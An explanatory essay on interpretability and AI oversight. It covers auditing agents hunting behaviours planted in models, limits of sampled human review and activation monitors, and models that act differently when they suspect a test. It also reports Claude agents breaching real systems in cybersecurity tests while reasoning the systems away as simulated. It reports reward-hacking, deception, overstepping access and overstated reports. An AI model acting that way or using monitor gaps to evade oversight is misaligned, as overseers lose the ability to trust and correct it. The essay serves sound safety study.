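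The agents' overall ranking closely followed the models' ranking in general capability (a rank correlation of 0.8). This is some evidence that agents will get better at interpreting as models improve. Neither GPT-6 Astra nor Claude Fable 5.2 was among the ten. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its agents did better than human researchers on a problem outside interpretability, which was finding ways to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision.

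### Looking for a planted behaviour

An agent can find the feature for Portuguese fairly easily because the target is known in advance. Checking a model for hidden bad habits is harder because the auditor doesn't know which habit, if any, to look for. Researchers therefore test auditors on models with planted habits, as Anthropic did with its Natural Language Autoencoders. When Anthropic first tried this with human teams in 2025, three of four found the hidden objective.

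In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* gave the same challenge to an AI agent that could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent succeeded in 13% of runs, and often failed because it stuck to an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the rate rose to 42%. If the runs were independent, the chance of at least one success in just four would be 43% (1 − 0.87⁴). So either the agents tended to make the same mistakes, or the combining agent often failed to recognise the right answer when one of them had found it.

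For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, including flattery and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, in 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B and trained the models not to admit to them. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, then investigated them. It could make ten guesses at the end and succeeded if any was right. This scoring rule is generous, because after a real audit that ended with ten suspicions, someone would still have to find out which was true.

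Using only ordinary conversation, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the target model. It used a helper model to write the beginnings of many different texts, which the target then continued. A related tool made the target write the user's side of a conversation. One target gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and when it played the user, it repeatedly wrote as people who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the agent a clue.

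White-box tools, which read or alter a model's activations, helped the agent with some models. In one group of models, the agent found a hidden bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder and in 14 with an activation oracle. On the models that had learned most thoroughly not to confess, the agent did slightly worse on average with white-box tools.

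Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for cases where a tool reveals the right evidence but doesn't help the agent using it. One target model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the answers needed to pass the tests. An autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, which was a good hint, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Agents also ignored useful tools and followed false leads from noisy ones. Better interpretability tools alone may not close this gap, though more capable agents may do better.

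### How to check an author who knows more than you

A person who can't judge an explanation directly can still test what follows from it.

The easiest test is whether the explanation predicts what the model does on new inputs. This exposes explanations that are too vague or that fit only the few examples they were based on. The checker doesn't need to know the subject, because it can compare the predictions with the model's actual activations. But the test can't distinguish a cause from something that accompanies it, as with the neuron for full stops. It also covers only the kinds of text that someone thought to include, so an explanation can pass and still be wrong about a rare input.

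Intervening on the named mechanism shows whether it has the claimed effect. In an example from a post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, a model answers "blue" when asked the colour of a sapphire. Three of its features have similar standard descriptions and look as if they could be about blue, but only one affects the answer when researchers reverse its activation. Someone who checked only the descriptions could easily pick the wrong feature. However, as with circuits, a successful intervention doesn't rule out a second route to the same answer.

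Planting facts is the only one of these checks that measures how often an auditor finds what is there. Without that rate, nobody could tell whether an audit that found nothing was reassuring. But the rate applies only to behaviours like the planted ones. In *AuditBench*, the agents' average success rate across tools was 51% on models that had learned a behaviour from documents describing it and then had the milder training against confessing. It was 22% on models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training. Nobody knows which group is more like a frontier model with a real problem. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that such narrow training may leave unusually clear traces, so behaviours that arise by themselves could be harder to find. The results for Anthropic's 2025 agent are harder still to generalise, because Anthropic developed and tested the agent on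 the same hidden objective.

A checker can also ask several explainers about the same feature and see whether they agree. If three explainers are each wrong about 10% of features and their mistakes are independent, all three will be wrong about only 0.1% of features. If they all make the same mistakes, all three will be wrong about 10%, and their agreement adds no evidence that they are right. Disagreement is still useful, because at least one explanation must be wrong or incomplete.

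### When agreement comes from memory

Agreement with human experts can be misleading too. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) asked an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 to explain circuits that already had published explanations. GPT-5 judged whether the agent's explanations matched the published ones, and the agent seemed to do quite well. But both models had memorised one of the circuits, which completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". When the researchers asked Claude about this circuit, it listed the components and what each one does without running any experiments. During the study, Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task.

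To test whether the agent used its experimental results at all, Haklay and colleagues mixed scrambled data into them. The agent's accuracy fell substantially once more than 70% of the data was scrambled, so it wasn't relying on memory alone. With less scrambling it did about as well as before, either because it remembered the answers or because it could still find the pattern despite the noise.

The experts weren't always right either. A published study had described one component of a small model as attending to the previous token, but on 150 ordinary texts, it attended most to that token in only 42% of cases. An agent that described the component more accurately than the experts did would get a lower score.

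Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a test that doesn't require a known answer. If an agent claims that two components do the same job, researchers swap parts of their weights and measure how much the model's predictions change. Each grouping of components gets a score from −1 to 1, which is higher if the components in each group are more interchangeable with one another than with components outside it. Across five tasks, the experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21, random ones between −0.28 and −0.18, and the agent's averaged between −0.13 and 0.07. The test can't reward memorised wording, but the agent's description of what two components do could be wrong even if they are perfectly interchangeable.

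### What a 5% sample misses

Human reviewers can notice things that no automatic score measures, such as a label that is technically accurate but leaves out the worrying part. But they can't review every label, because the public autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B alone have more than four million features.

Suppose an AI system writes a million explanations, ten of them are dangerously wrong, and reviewers examine a random 5%. Each dangerous explanation has a 95% chance of escaping review, so the chance that all ten escape is

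0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

The reviewers would read 50,000 explanations and still miss all ten about 60% of the time. At five minutes per explanation, the reading would take one person roughly two years of full-time work. The reviewers would have to read about 26% of the explanations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the ten, and about 99.5% for a 95% chance of seeing all ten.

This also assumes that reviewers recognise every dangerous error they see, but they could realistically miss some when the explainer knows more than they do. If they recognise only half, the chance of missing all ten rises to about 78% (0.975¹⁰).

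Random sampling does work well for common errors. If 2% of the million explanations were wrong, the sample would contain about 1,000 of the wrong ones, and reviewers could estimate the error rate to within about 0.1 percentage points. But they could correctly report that 98% of the explanations are right without knowing anything about the ten that matter.

Reviewers could do better by reading the riskiest explanations first. If an automatic ranking put eight of the ten among the top 50,000, reviewers would see all eight with the same amount of work. But a feature that helps a model cheat may be labeled "software testing", and a ranking based on the explanations would not move it up the list.

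### Errors that spread

Barez and colleagues point out that human investigators are at least somewhat independent of one another, whereas a single explainer can repeat the same mistake across every feature it analyses. If it tends to label every feature for computer code "Python", thousands of labels will be wrong in the same way. Checking a sample of the labels can reveal a mistake this common.

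Errors that the explainer shares with the target are harder to notice. Suppose the target has learned a false claim about a drug's side effects and has a feature for it. An explainer trained on similar text may have learned the same claim, and would label the feature "side effects of the drug" without flagging the claim as false. The label would predict the feature's activations well, and interventions would support it. A copy of the target is especially likely to share its errors, although copies also tend to be better at reading its activations. Developers could use a copy to write explanations and an unrelated model to test them, but the unrelated model may share some of the errors, because models from different companies also learn from similar text.

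People may also trust a report because it reads well. Barez and colleagues warn that automated analyses can look rigorous while being incomplete, because language models may report only positive results or tell users what they seem to want to hear. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) evaluates interpretability research by checking reports against their code and data. According to one write-up, the evidence "strongly supports" the proposed circuit. But the results file, unlike the write-up, showed that the circuit on its own retained −4.2% of the model's performance, which is worse than random.

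If developers use automated explanations to improve a model, then use that model to write the next explanations, mistakes in the first round can become training data for the second and end up permanent. Scores may keep rising as the models learn what the scoring program rewards, without anyone understanding more. This isn't inevitable, since Li and colleagues' explainers slightly improved on the automatic labels they learned from. But the researchers could show this only because they checked the descriptions against the target model's activations and not just against other descriptions.

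An explainer might also mislead people deliberately, and Barez and colleagues rate automated interpretability's robustness to deception as low.

### The safeguards that Barez and colleagues propose

Their framework has five layers:

1. **Human review.** Experts examine a random share of explanations, for example 5%, that covers different kinds of features and levels of difficulty. They aren't told which ones the automatic checks have flagged or approved.
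2. **Consistency and causal tests.** The system explains the same thing several times, with different settings or models, and sends disagreements for review. It also tests some explanations by intervening on the target.
3. **Stress tests.** Auditors build features designed to fool the system and see whether it is fooled.
4. **Error rates.** The system states how confident it is, and auditors measure its accuracy on mechanisms they already understand. Every set of findings comes with an estimated error rate.
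5. **Rules for regulators.** An automated explanation counts as a hypothesis until it passes human or causal checks. Regulators repeat earlier analyses when the system improves or the target model changes.

The blind review is a good idea because people who know that a program has approved an explanation may look at it less carefully. Covering different kinds of features also helps if dangerous errors are concentrated in one kind that a purely random sample would barely include. If the errors are scattered, it doesn't help much, and the 60% figure still applies.

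The causal tests are probably the most valuable part of the framework because they depend on what the target does, not on anyone's opinion of the explanation. Repeated explanations are weaker evidence because explainers can make the same errors. An agent that plans a sound test but misreads the result will still give a confident answer, so someone has to check its conclusion against the data, as *The Story is Not the Science* does.

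Accuracy on known mechanisms is hard to measure. Barez and colleagues suggest using earlier human analyses as the known answers, but Haklay and colleagues found that models may have memorised such analyses and that some of the analyses are doubtful. Circuits built from known programs, like those Khan and colleagues used, avoid both problems, but they have only two components on average, so an error rate measured on them is weak evidence of the error rate on a frontier model. Regulators could therefore place too much confidence in the estimate.

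Barez and colleagues want people to set the goals, investigate failures and make the final decisions, while AI systems do the work in between. For instance, they suggest that a system label many features and that people then study the ones whose labels seem relevant to safety. This is a sensible use of scarce experts, but they won't see a dangerous feature with a harmless label unless it turns up in the random sample or fails another check. Keeping the results current would also take a lot of work, because each new model needs its own analysis.

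## Could people follow a correct explanation of a model more capable than they are?

People could probably follow correct explanations of many things a more capable model does, but not a complete explanation of the whole model. Chess grandmasters have already learned ideas from a program that plays far better than they do. Most arguments that people could never follow a correct explanation are about complete and perfectly accurate ones. Even if an AI system explained every part of a model and every explanation passed its checks, a person might be unable to take them all in.

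### Too long, too unfamiliar or too detailed

A correct explanation may be too long for a person to read. If a model has ten million neurons and each has a correct description of twenty words, the descriptions come to 200 million words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 13,300 hours to read them, or nearly seven working years. Neurons can also have effects in combination, and ten million neurons form about 50 trillion pairs. Reading twenty words about each pair would take about 33 million working years.

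The length of an explanation is the easiest obstacle to overcome. A hundred people could read the descriptions of single neurons in under a month, and a developer with one question could search for the relevant ones and ignore the rest. No single reader would know the whole model, just as no single engineer knows every part of an airliner. Pairs of neurons are a bigger problem, because most of them probably don't matter and someone has to find the ones that do.

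An explanation can also be short but use concepts that people lack. "The model moved its bishop because of concept 37" doesn't help readers who don't know concept 37, unless they can learn it.

The hardest case is an explanation that nobody can shorten without losing what matters. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019) gives the example of an AI system that decides on mortgages by weighing a hundred facts about each applicant. An explanation that lists all hundred with their weights is accurate but not very useful. One that gives only the two most important facts is easy to understand but may be wrong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that those two facts together add 10 points in the applicant's favour and the other 98 subtract 0.2 points each. Someone reading the short explanation would expect the applicant to get the loan, but the system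 refuses it because the total is −9.6.

Sometimes an explanation is long only because people lack the right concept. Hyperdimensional compares AI models to steam engines, which people used long before they understood them. Trying to understand them eventually produced thermodynamics, and engineers can now explain in a few sentences what earlier builders could only work out by trial and error.

### Arguments for a limit in principle

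Yampolskiy argues that some decisions of a superintelligent system will never be explainable. He describes two limits. Unexplainability means that for certain decisions, no explanation can be both 100% accurate and comprehensible. Incomprehensibility means that for certain decisions, no human can completely understand any 100% accurate explanation. Both limits apply only to explanations that are 100% accurate, and he accepts that a somewhat inaccurate explanation can be comprehensible. So even if he is right, people could still have good partial accounts.

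One of his arguments treats explaining as a kind of compression, in which an explanation must be shorter than the full model but keep everything relevant to the decision. There are eight strings of three binary digits but only seven shorter strings, counting the empty one, so no method can shorten all eight and still tell them apart. The same is true at any length, and fewer than one in 500 long strings can be shortened by ten or more digits.

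The counting argument is mathematically correct, but it is about strings in general, most of which are random. A trained model isn't random, and a person can describe some of its procedures, such as the one for finding state capitals, in a sentence. The argument doesn't show how many of a real model's decisions lack a short explanation. Lillicrap and Kording's point about everyday facts, such as what balloons are made of, is stronger because it identifies a kind of knowledge that seems hard to compress.

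Yampolskiy considers whether a system could make only decisions it can explain. He rejects the idea because the system would sometimes pass over the best decision, and doing so could be unsafe. That is a real drawback, but in some settings people might reasonably accept a slightly worse decision that they can check.

Yampolskiy also appeals to Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent formal system that can handle basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. He compares decisions to mathematical conjectures and explanations to proofs, and concludes that some decisions have no explanation. But an explanation in this sense is a proof that the decision was *correct*, such as a proof that a chess program's queen sacrifice forces checkmate in 12 moves. Developers usually want to know how the program arrived at the move. Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent that, because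 the program arrived at it by a finite calculation, and anyone with the weights can rerun the calculation and confirm every step.

Yampolskiy's argument from human limits is more plausible. People can hold about seven items in short-term memory, while a machine could hold a trillion. He suggests that nobody could grasp a concept that required an IQ above 250, since nobody has scored that high. But IQ tests rank people against one another, so it isn't clear what it would mean for a concept to require a particular score. People can also write things down, and mathematicians follow proofs with far more than seven steps. Still, a small child can't follow even a rough account of quantum physics, and some rough accounts could be equally out of reach for adults. The argument from human limits is therefore his only one that could apply to partial explanations too.

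The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge is known for a different point, that nobody can fully predict an agent smarter than themselves. Anyone who could predict every move of a better chess player could play those moves and be just as good. This limits only detailed prediction, since a beginner can still be almost certain that a champion will win. It doesn't limit explanation, because a move that nobody foresaw may be easy to understand once someone points out the checkmate. Yampolskiy also separates unpredictability from his two limits. Developers can get around the limit on prediction by running a copy of the model on the same input, although this doesn't explain the model's behavior.

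### Explanations that exist but are hard to find

Other results concern the search for an explanation. In *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) proved that explaining a cognitive system through its circuits is computationally hard even without the practical obstacles researchers usually face, and that settling for an approximate answer doesn't remove the difficulty.

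A toy network from Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, shows how a search can go wrong. The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are each 0 or 1, and six components:

- A gives x₂.
- B and C each give x₁.
- D and E each give 1 if the inputs differ and 0 if they match.
- F always gives 0.

The network outputs 1 if an odd number of components give 1. B and C cancel out, as do D and E, so the output always equals x₂. Component A alone would give the same output.

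Suppose a researcher has narrowed the circuit down to A, B and C. Removing any one of them makes the circuit fail, so all three seem necessary, but the circuit still works if B and C are both removed. A researcher could also end up with B and D, which together give x₂. Removing either one makes this circuit fail, but it is twice as large as it needs to be.

Stronger guarantees about a circuit take more checks to establish. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, introduced a weak standard that requires a circuit to contain at least one necessary component. In a network with 1,000 components, a researcher can find a circuit that meets this standard with roughly ten checks. Making sure that every component in the circuit is necessary can take about a million checks, and finding the smallest circuit by trying every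 combination would take 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

These difficulties also affect partial explanations, because a circuit usually explains just one behaviour. But proofs of this kind normally concern the worst case, and researchers do find small circuits in practice, such as the six neurons that determine which word follows "an". The proofs also don't show whether a person could understand a circuit once it is found.

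### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

The best evidence that people can learn from a more capable machine comes from chess. Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched its network for ideas that human players didn't have, then tried to teach them to four top grandmasters, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik.

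The researchers assumed that each concept is a direction in AlphaZero's activations. AlphaZero considers many possible continuations before it moves, so they compared the line of play it chose with lines it rejected. If it chose a line because of some concept, the positions in that line should contain more of the concept. They therefore looked for a direction **v**, with as few non-zero numbers as possible, such that

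**v** · **z**ₜ⁺ ≥ **v** · **z**ₜ⁻ at every step *t*

Here **z**ₜ⁺ is the network's activation at step *t* of the chosen line, and **z**ₜ⁻ is its activation at the same step of a rejected line. For concepts that AlphaZero uses to avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

They then filtered the concepts, first by whether they could be taught. For each concept, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it and tested that version on new positions. This removed 97.6% of the concepts. Many of the rejected concepts may have been familiar or applied to only a single position. Next, the researchers checked whether each remaining concept was new to people by trying to rebuild it from the activations that human games produce and from those that AlphaZero's own games produce. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the better match, which removed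 27.1% of those left.

Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's calculations for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

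Three of the players had 12 puzzles at each stage and the fourth had 16. Together they improved from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. The fourth player solved just one more puzzle than before.

One grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on a particular concept at first, and two of four afterwards. In one of the early puzzles, AlphaZero puts a bishop on a square where a pawn can chase it away, then retreats it to another square. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to that other square. AlphaZero's detour takes an extra move, but it draws the pawn forward, which weakens the defence of Black's king. White can later exploit this by giving up the queen. The grandmaster hadn't predicted the detour, but after seeing AlphaZero's calculations, called it "clever" and could explain why.

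The teaching didn't always work. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before being taught a concept about valuing space over material, but missed it in a new puzzle afterwards. The players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose a different one, so the scores may understate what they learned.

However, the study had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied unrelated puzzles, so some of the improvement could have come from getting used to AlphaZero's style or from easier puzzles in the last stage. The grandmasters were also among the best players in the world, and a concept that Kramnik could only just learn might be too hard for most people. They also learned only some of the concepts AlphaZero applies to a position, not which steps inside its network lead to a move.

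### Models that teach people about themselves

Unlike AlphaZero, a language model could answer the grandmasters' questions. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that models actively teach people how the models work. Over a long conversation, the model would work out what the person knows and where they are confused, and offer explanations without waiting for the right question. The paper draws on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn most from tasks slightly beyond what they can do alone. For instance, a model could find that a chess player understands sacrifices but struggles with slower, positional play, and choose puzzles to suit.

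The examples are hypothetical, but Kim and colleagues propose a way to test whether a person has learned from a model. Suppose a model has been teaching someone what it counts as a good answer. Researchers show the person some new answers, ask which ones the model would rate highly, and compare the predictions with its actual ratings. Someone who only felt better informed would do badly. If researchers have nothing to check predictions against, they can instead measure whether the person gets better at a task, such as winning chess games.

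Kim and colleagues admit that models often can't accurately explain their own behaviour, and that talking to a model can fail to reveal important behaviours, especially if the model is deceptive. For high-stakes safety work, they think methods that inspect the model directly may be better. Yampolskiy warns that an advanced AI system could tailor believable lies to what a particular person is able to understand. This would be easier for a model that kept track of its pupil's misconceptions. Kim and colleagues suggest combining conversation with direct inspection. Researchers would alter the model's activations while talking to it and compare its explanations with the changes they had made, much as surgeons talk to a patient during awake brain surgery.

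### New words for machine concepts

A concept is easier to teach when it has a name. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and models need new words for the concepts they don't share. A model's idea of a "good" answer may differ from any person's, and using the same word for both hides the difference. People could use a long description instead of a new word, but without the word "house" they would struggle to talk about houseboats and courthouses. They also doubt that a complete map of a model's circuits would be enough to understand it. Biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* and still don't properly understand how the system works.

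In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added new words to the small open model Gemma-3-4B-it. They trained only the list of numbers that represents each new word, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Each of the 2,100 training examples used a new word to ask for an answer and paired that request with a reply that had a certain property, such as being one sentence long. Across seven properties, the new words closed an average of 92% of the gap between the model's normal answers and the training examples.

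The researchers then asked the model what each new word meant. They tested each description by putting it in the prompt in place of the word. The descriptions closed 83% of the gap on average, though some did much worse. One new word made the model use "like" about as often as the training examples did, but the model's description of it closed only 32% of the gap.

When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of the word for one-sentence answers, its suggestions included "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut the average length of Gemma's answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, even though the suggestion had looked like a mistake. The same request cut the median answer from Gemini-2.5-Flash, another Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms.

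A description can therefore work on a model and still mean nothing to a person. The prompt test can't detect this because it measures only what the model does. Kim and colleagues' test of whether a person can predict the model would be a better check. The experiments also mostly used properties that people already have words for, such as brevity and flattery, so they don't show that people can learn an unfamiliar concept this way.

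Hewitt writes in *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a summary of this work, that explaining models through human concepts becomes less likely to succeed as models advance. Cammarata's evidence that most neurons have a recognisable meaning suggests that people may need fewer new words than Hewitt expects.

### Proofs that computers check before people understand them

AI systems can produce correct arguments that people don't yet follow. In 2026, they solved famous open problems in mathematics, and computers checked some of the proofs before mathematicians had understood them.

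To use a proof checker, someone first writes the theorem in a formal language. A simple theorem might be "for every number *n*, there is a prime number larger than *n*". The proof is a series of steps, and the checker confirms that each one follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. A reader who understands the theorem and trusts the checker can accept the result, even if the proof runs to a million lines. But the reader needs to check the theorem's wording, because if someone mistakenly wrote "for some number *n*", the checker would accept a proof of a trivial claim.

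Computer checking gives people good reason to trust a proof without understanding it. The organisers of STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, want understanding as well. In *Explaining the New Policies*, they write that AI tools make it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding them or the field. They worry that authors will give talks and be unable to answer basic questions about their own papers.

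STOC's *Call for Papers* sets experimental rules for 2027. Every listed author must be human, no author may appear on more than five submissions, and papers are public and carry their authors' names. Each paper needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the work. Authors may use AI to write the paper and prepare the slides, but a person must give the talk. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

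The video is a limited test of understanding. An author could rehearse an explanation that a model had written, and viewers can't ask questions. Reviewers also don't have to watch it. A live conversation would be harder to fake, but it would take a lot of reviewers' time.

The rules also aren't evidence that AI-generated proofs are beyond human understanding, because an author who can't explain a proof may not have tried. The organisers seem to assume that an author who makes the effort can explain the main ideas in about half an hour.

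### Why a model's internals are harder to check

Developers can't yet get the same assurance about a model's internals, because nobody has formally defined what a correct explanation would be. Claims such as "this feature represents Texas" and "the model isn't deceiving its user" lack the precise meaning that lets a computer work with a claim like "there is always a larger prime."

Hadad and colleagues do formalise part of the problem. They require a circuit to give nearly the same output as the whole network for every input in some region:

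‖f_C(**z**) − f_G(**z**)‖ ≤ δ for every **z** in the region

Here f_C(**z**) is the circuit's output for input **z**, f_G(**z**) is the whole network's output, and δ is the largest difference allowed. For an image-recognition model, the region might contain every image whose pixels differ only slightly from those of a particular photo. A verification program can try to prove that the condition holds throughout the region. A proof gives a much stronger guarantee than a test on sample images. Hadad and colleagues found that even tiny changes to the input could make circuits found by sampling disagree with the network.

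But proving that a circuit matches the network's output doesn't prove that anyone has described the circuit correctly. More than one circuit may also match. In the toy network, A alone gives the right answer for every input, and so do B and D together, so a perfect match doesn't show which is the explanation.

Developers would also have to define the region. This is fairly easy for small changes to a photo, but nobody knows how to define the set of all conversations in which a language model might deceive someone. For now, developers have to rely on experiments, which cover only the cases someone tries, whereas the proof about primes covers every number.

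## Can people oversee a model they do not understand?

People already oversee models they don't understand by testing them, reading their transcripts and limiting what they can access. In 2026 these methods caught a good deal of misbehaviour. They work best when misbehaviour leaves visible evidence. They are much weaker against a model that behaves well in tests for reasons that won't hold later, and developers find that possibility harder to rule out as models become more capable.

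An overseer's job is deciding whether to release a model, watching it in use, investigating incidents and correcting the causes of faults. Understanding the model would help with each task in a different way.

### Deciding whether to release a model

Suppose a model refuses to delete a company's files in every test its developer runs. It may have learned not to destroy other people's data, or it may have recognised that it was being tested. A developer who understood the model could tell which explanation was right, and therefore whether the model would keep refusing in real use.

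In 2025, Amodei hoped for a "brain scan" that would have a high probability of finding a wide range of problems in a model, such as a tendency to deceive or weaknesses that let users get around safeguards. Developers would scan a model, train it further to fix the problem and scan it again, as a doctor scans a patient before and after treatment. He thought such scans would probably become a key part of how Anthropic tests and releases its most capable models.

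For now, developers mostly judge models by their behaviour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, describes three kinds of evidence, none of which requires anyone to explain the model's internals. Fixed tests check for known faults. Observations from training and real use show what the model does on a wider range of tasks. Auditor agents search for ways to make the model misbehave and adapt each attempt to the last response.

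A model that passes every test may still fail occasionally. If it passes all of 10,000 independent tests, its developer can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 0.03% of the time (3/10,000). At a million uses a day, that could still mean up to about 300 failures a day. The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use.

Models often behave differently in tests than in real use, and their behavior in tests can be better or worse. OpenAI studied models that often reason about what a test is looking for. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although OpenAI had expected them to behave better in tests. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. Such tests therefore seem more useful for ranking models than for estimating how often a model will misbehave.

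Looking inside a model can correct a misleading score. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did nothing wrong in any of 100 scenarios that Anthropic had built to tempt it, but its responses in more than 80% of them mentioned a suspicion that the scenario was a test. When researchers shifted the model's activations away from that suspicion, it misbehaved in up to 8% or 9% of scenarios, though most versions of the shift gave 5% or less. Random shifts had no such effect. The previous model's rate was about 11%, so Sonnet 4.5 still looked no worse than its predecessor. Anyone who had seen only the original score of zero would have been somewhat too confident in the model.

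Developers also use models internally before releasing them, so a decision about public release comes too late to prevent harm from that use. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI told reporters that published evaluations may not represent how companies have actually used their models (Gioino, 2026, *We can't trust them completely*).

If the understanding gap widens, good test results will justify less confidence. OpenAI warns that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next, and that evidence that was sufficient for one generation may not be enough for its successor. Developers can keep making tests more realistic, but if a model writes down little of its reasoning, they may not be able to tell when the tests are no longer realistic enough.

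### Watching a model in use

An overseer who understood a model could catch a harmful plan that the model never wrote down. Without that understanding, developers can have another AI model read its transcripts. Some also use simple classifiers on the model's activations, which is a kind of partial understanding. A classifier can detect a pattern associated with cheating even if nobody can explain how the model came to cheat.

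OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system with four layers. Activation probes do the initial screening, and a model then reviews the agent's recent reasoning and actions. If that model flags something, an investigative agent reconstructs what happened. For sensitive work, a further automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs and other records to determine whether to alert a person.

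The probes are deliberately oversensitive, so they raise some false alarms. OpenAI is still assessing whether they can detect unknown kinds of misbehaviour, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*. The company therefore also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag. A 5% sample can reveal misbehaviour that recurs often, but it would probably miss a single very damaging act.

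NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains that OpenAI sends its frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal Codex traffic directly to the reviewer, without using the probes first. This is stricter than sampling because the reviewer checks all of it. But for some of OpenAI's most sensitive work, the first check is then a model reading text, and models are putting less of their reasoning into text.

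Anthropic has gone further in monitoring models' internals. It is basing production monitors on tools that translate activations into text. Lindsey writes that these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary defence, but his team is working on them because it expects the older methods to weaken.

Activation monitors seem most promising for kinds of misbehaviour that developers already know. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal in models that cheat for reward, and probes that detect it in real time. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, but its result fits other results from probes. But developers need examples of misbehaviour to train a probe, and nobody has examples of a kind that hasn't occurred yet. Henry also points to research in which a probe's detection rate fell to zero when attackers had access to the probe or control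 over the model's training.

Imperfect monitors can still be useful together. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, which Henry quotes, Nanda argues that interpretability is a useful layer of defence if it has some signal and its errors are "de-correlated" from those of the other layers, because it then catches some of what they miss.

Monitors also have to be switched on. OpenAI's misbehaviour monitors were off during the cybersecurity tests in which July's Hugging Face incident began. When OpenAI replayed the incident with its current monitors, they alerted the security team more than 30 hours before the point when the agents had breached Hugging Face's systems. Turning the monitors on would have made a large difference in July, while better explanations of the model would have made little. In September, with monitoring on, OpenAI detected a real breach of containment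 within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

### Investigating an incident

After an incident, investigators can usually learn what the model did from records of its actions. They also need to know why the model acted as it did, because one that mistook a real company for part of an exercise needs a different remedy from one that would have done the same thing without that mistake.

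Anthropic faced this question in 2026, after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems in four cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for such incidents. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. One person would need more than 4,000 working years to read them all at a minute each, so a simple scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

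To find out why the models had acted as they did, Anthropic read their written reasoning, questioned them, and reran the incidents from chosen points in a simulated environment, sometimes after editing the transcript. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that in the reruns, Claude Mythos 5 treated the outputs of its tools as signs of a real system only 1% of the time. It called them simulated 72% of the time and otherwise didn't address whether they were real. But separate copies of Mythos 5 that weren't working on the task judged 79% of the same outputs to be real.

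So the model could recognise the evidence but explained it away when it had a goal to pursue, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning. Adding stronger evidence to the transcript raised the share of runs in which the model acknowledged possible harm to real people only from 10% to 17%. But when researchers told it directly that its actions affected the real internet, it never carried out the attack.

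This is impressive work for methods that don't require understanding the model's internals. It also offers some reassurance about using Claude to review Claude's transcripts, since a fresh copy without the goal was much less biased. But the reruns can't show whether Mythos 5 internally represented the systems as real while it wrote that they were simulated. Lindsey says incident investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking", and that his team has put significant effort into them. The findings SC Media reports come from transcripts, questioning and reruns.

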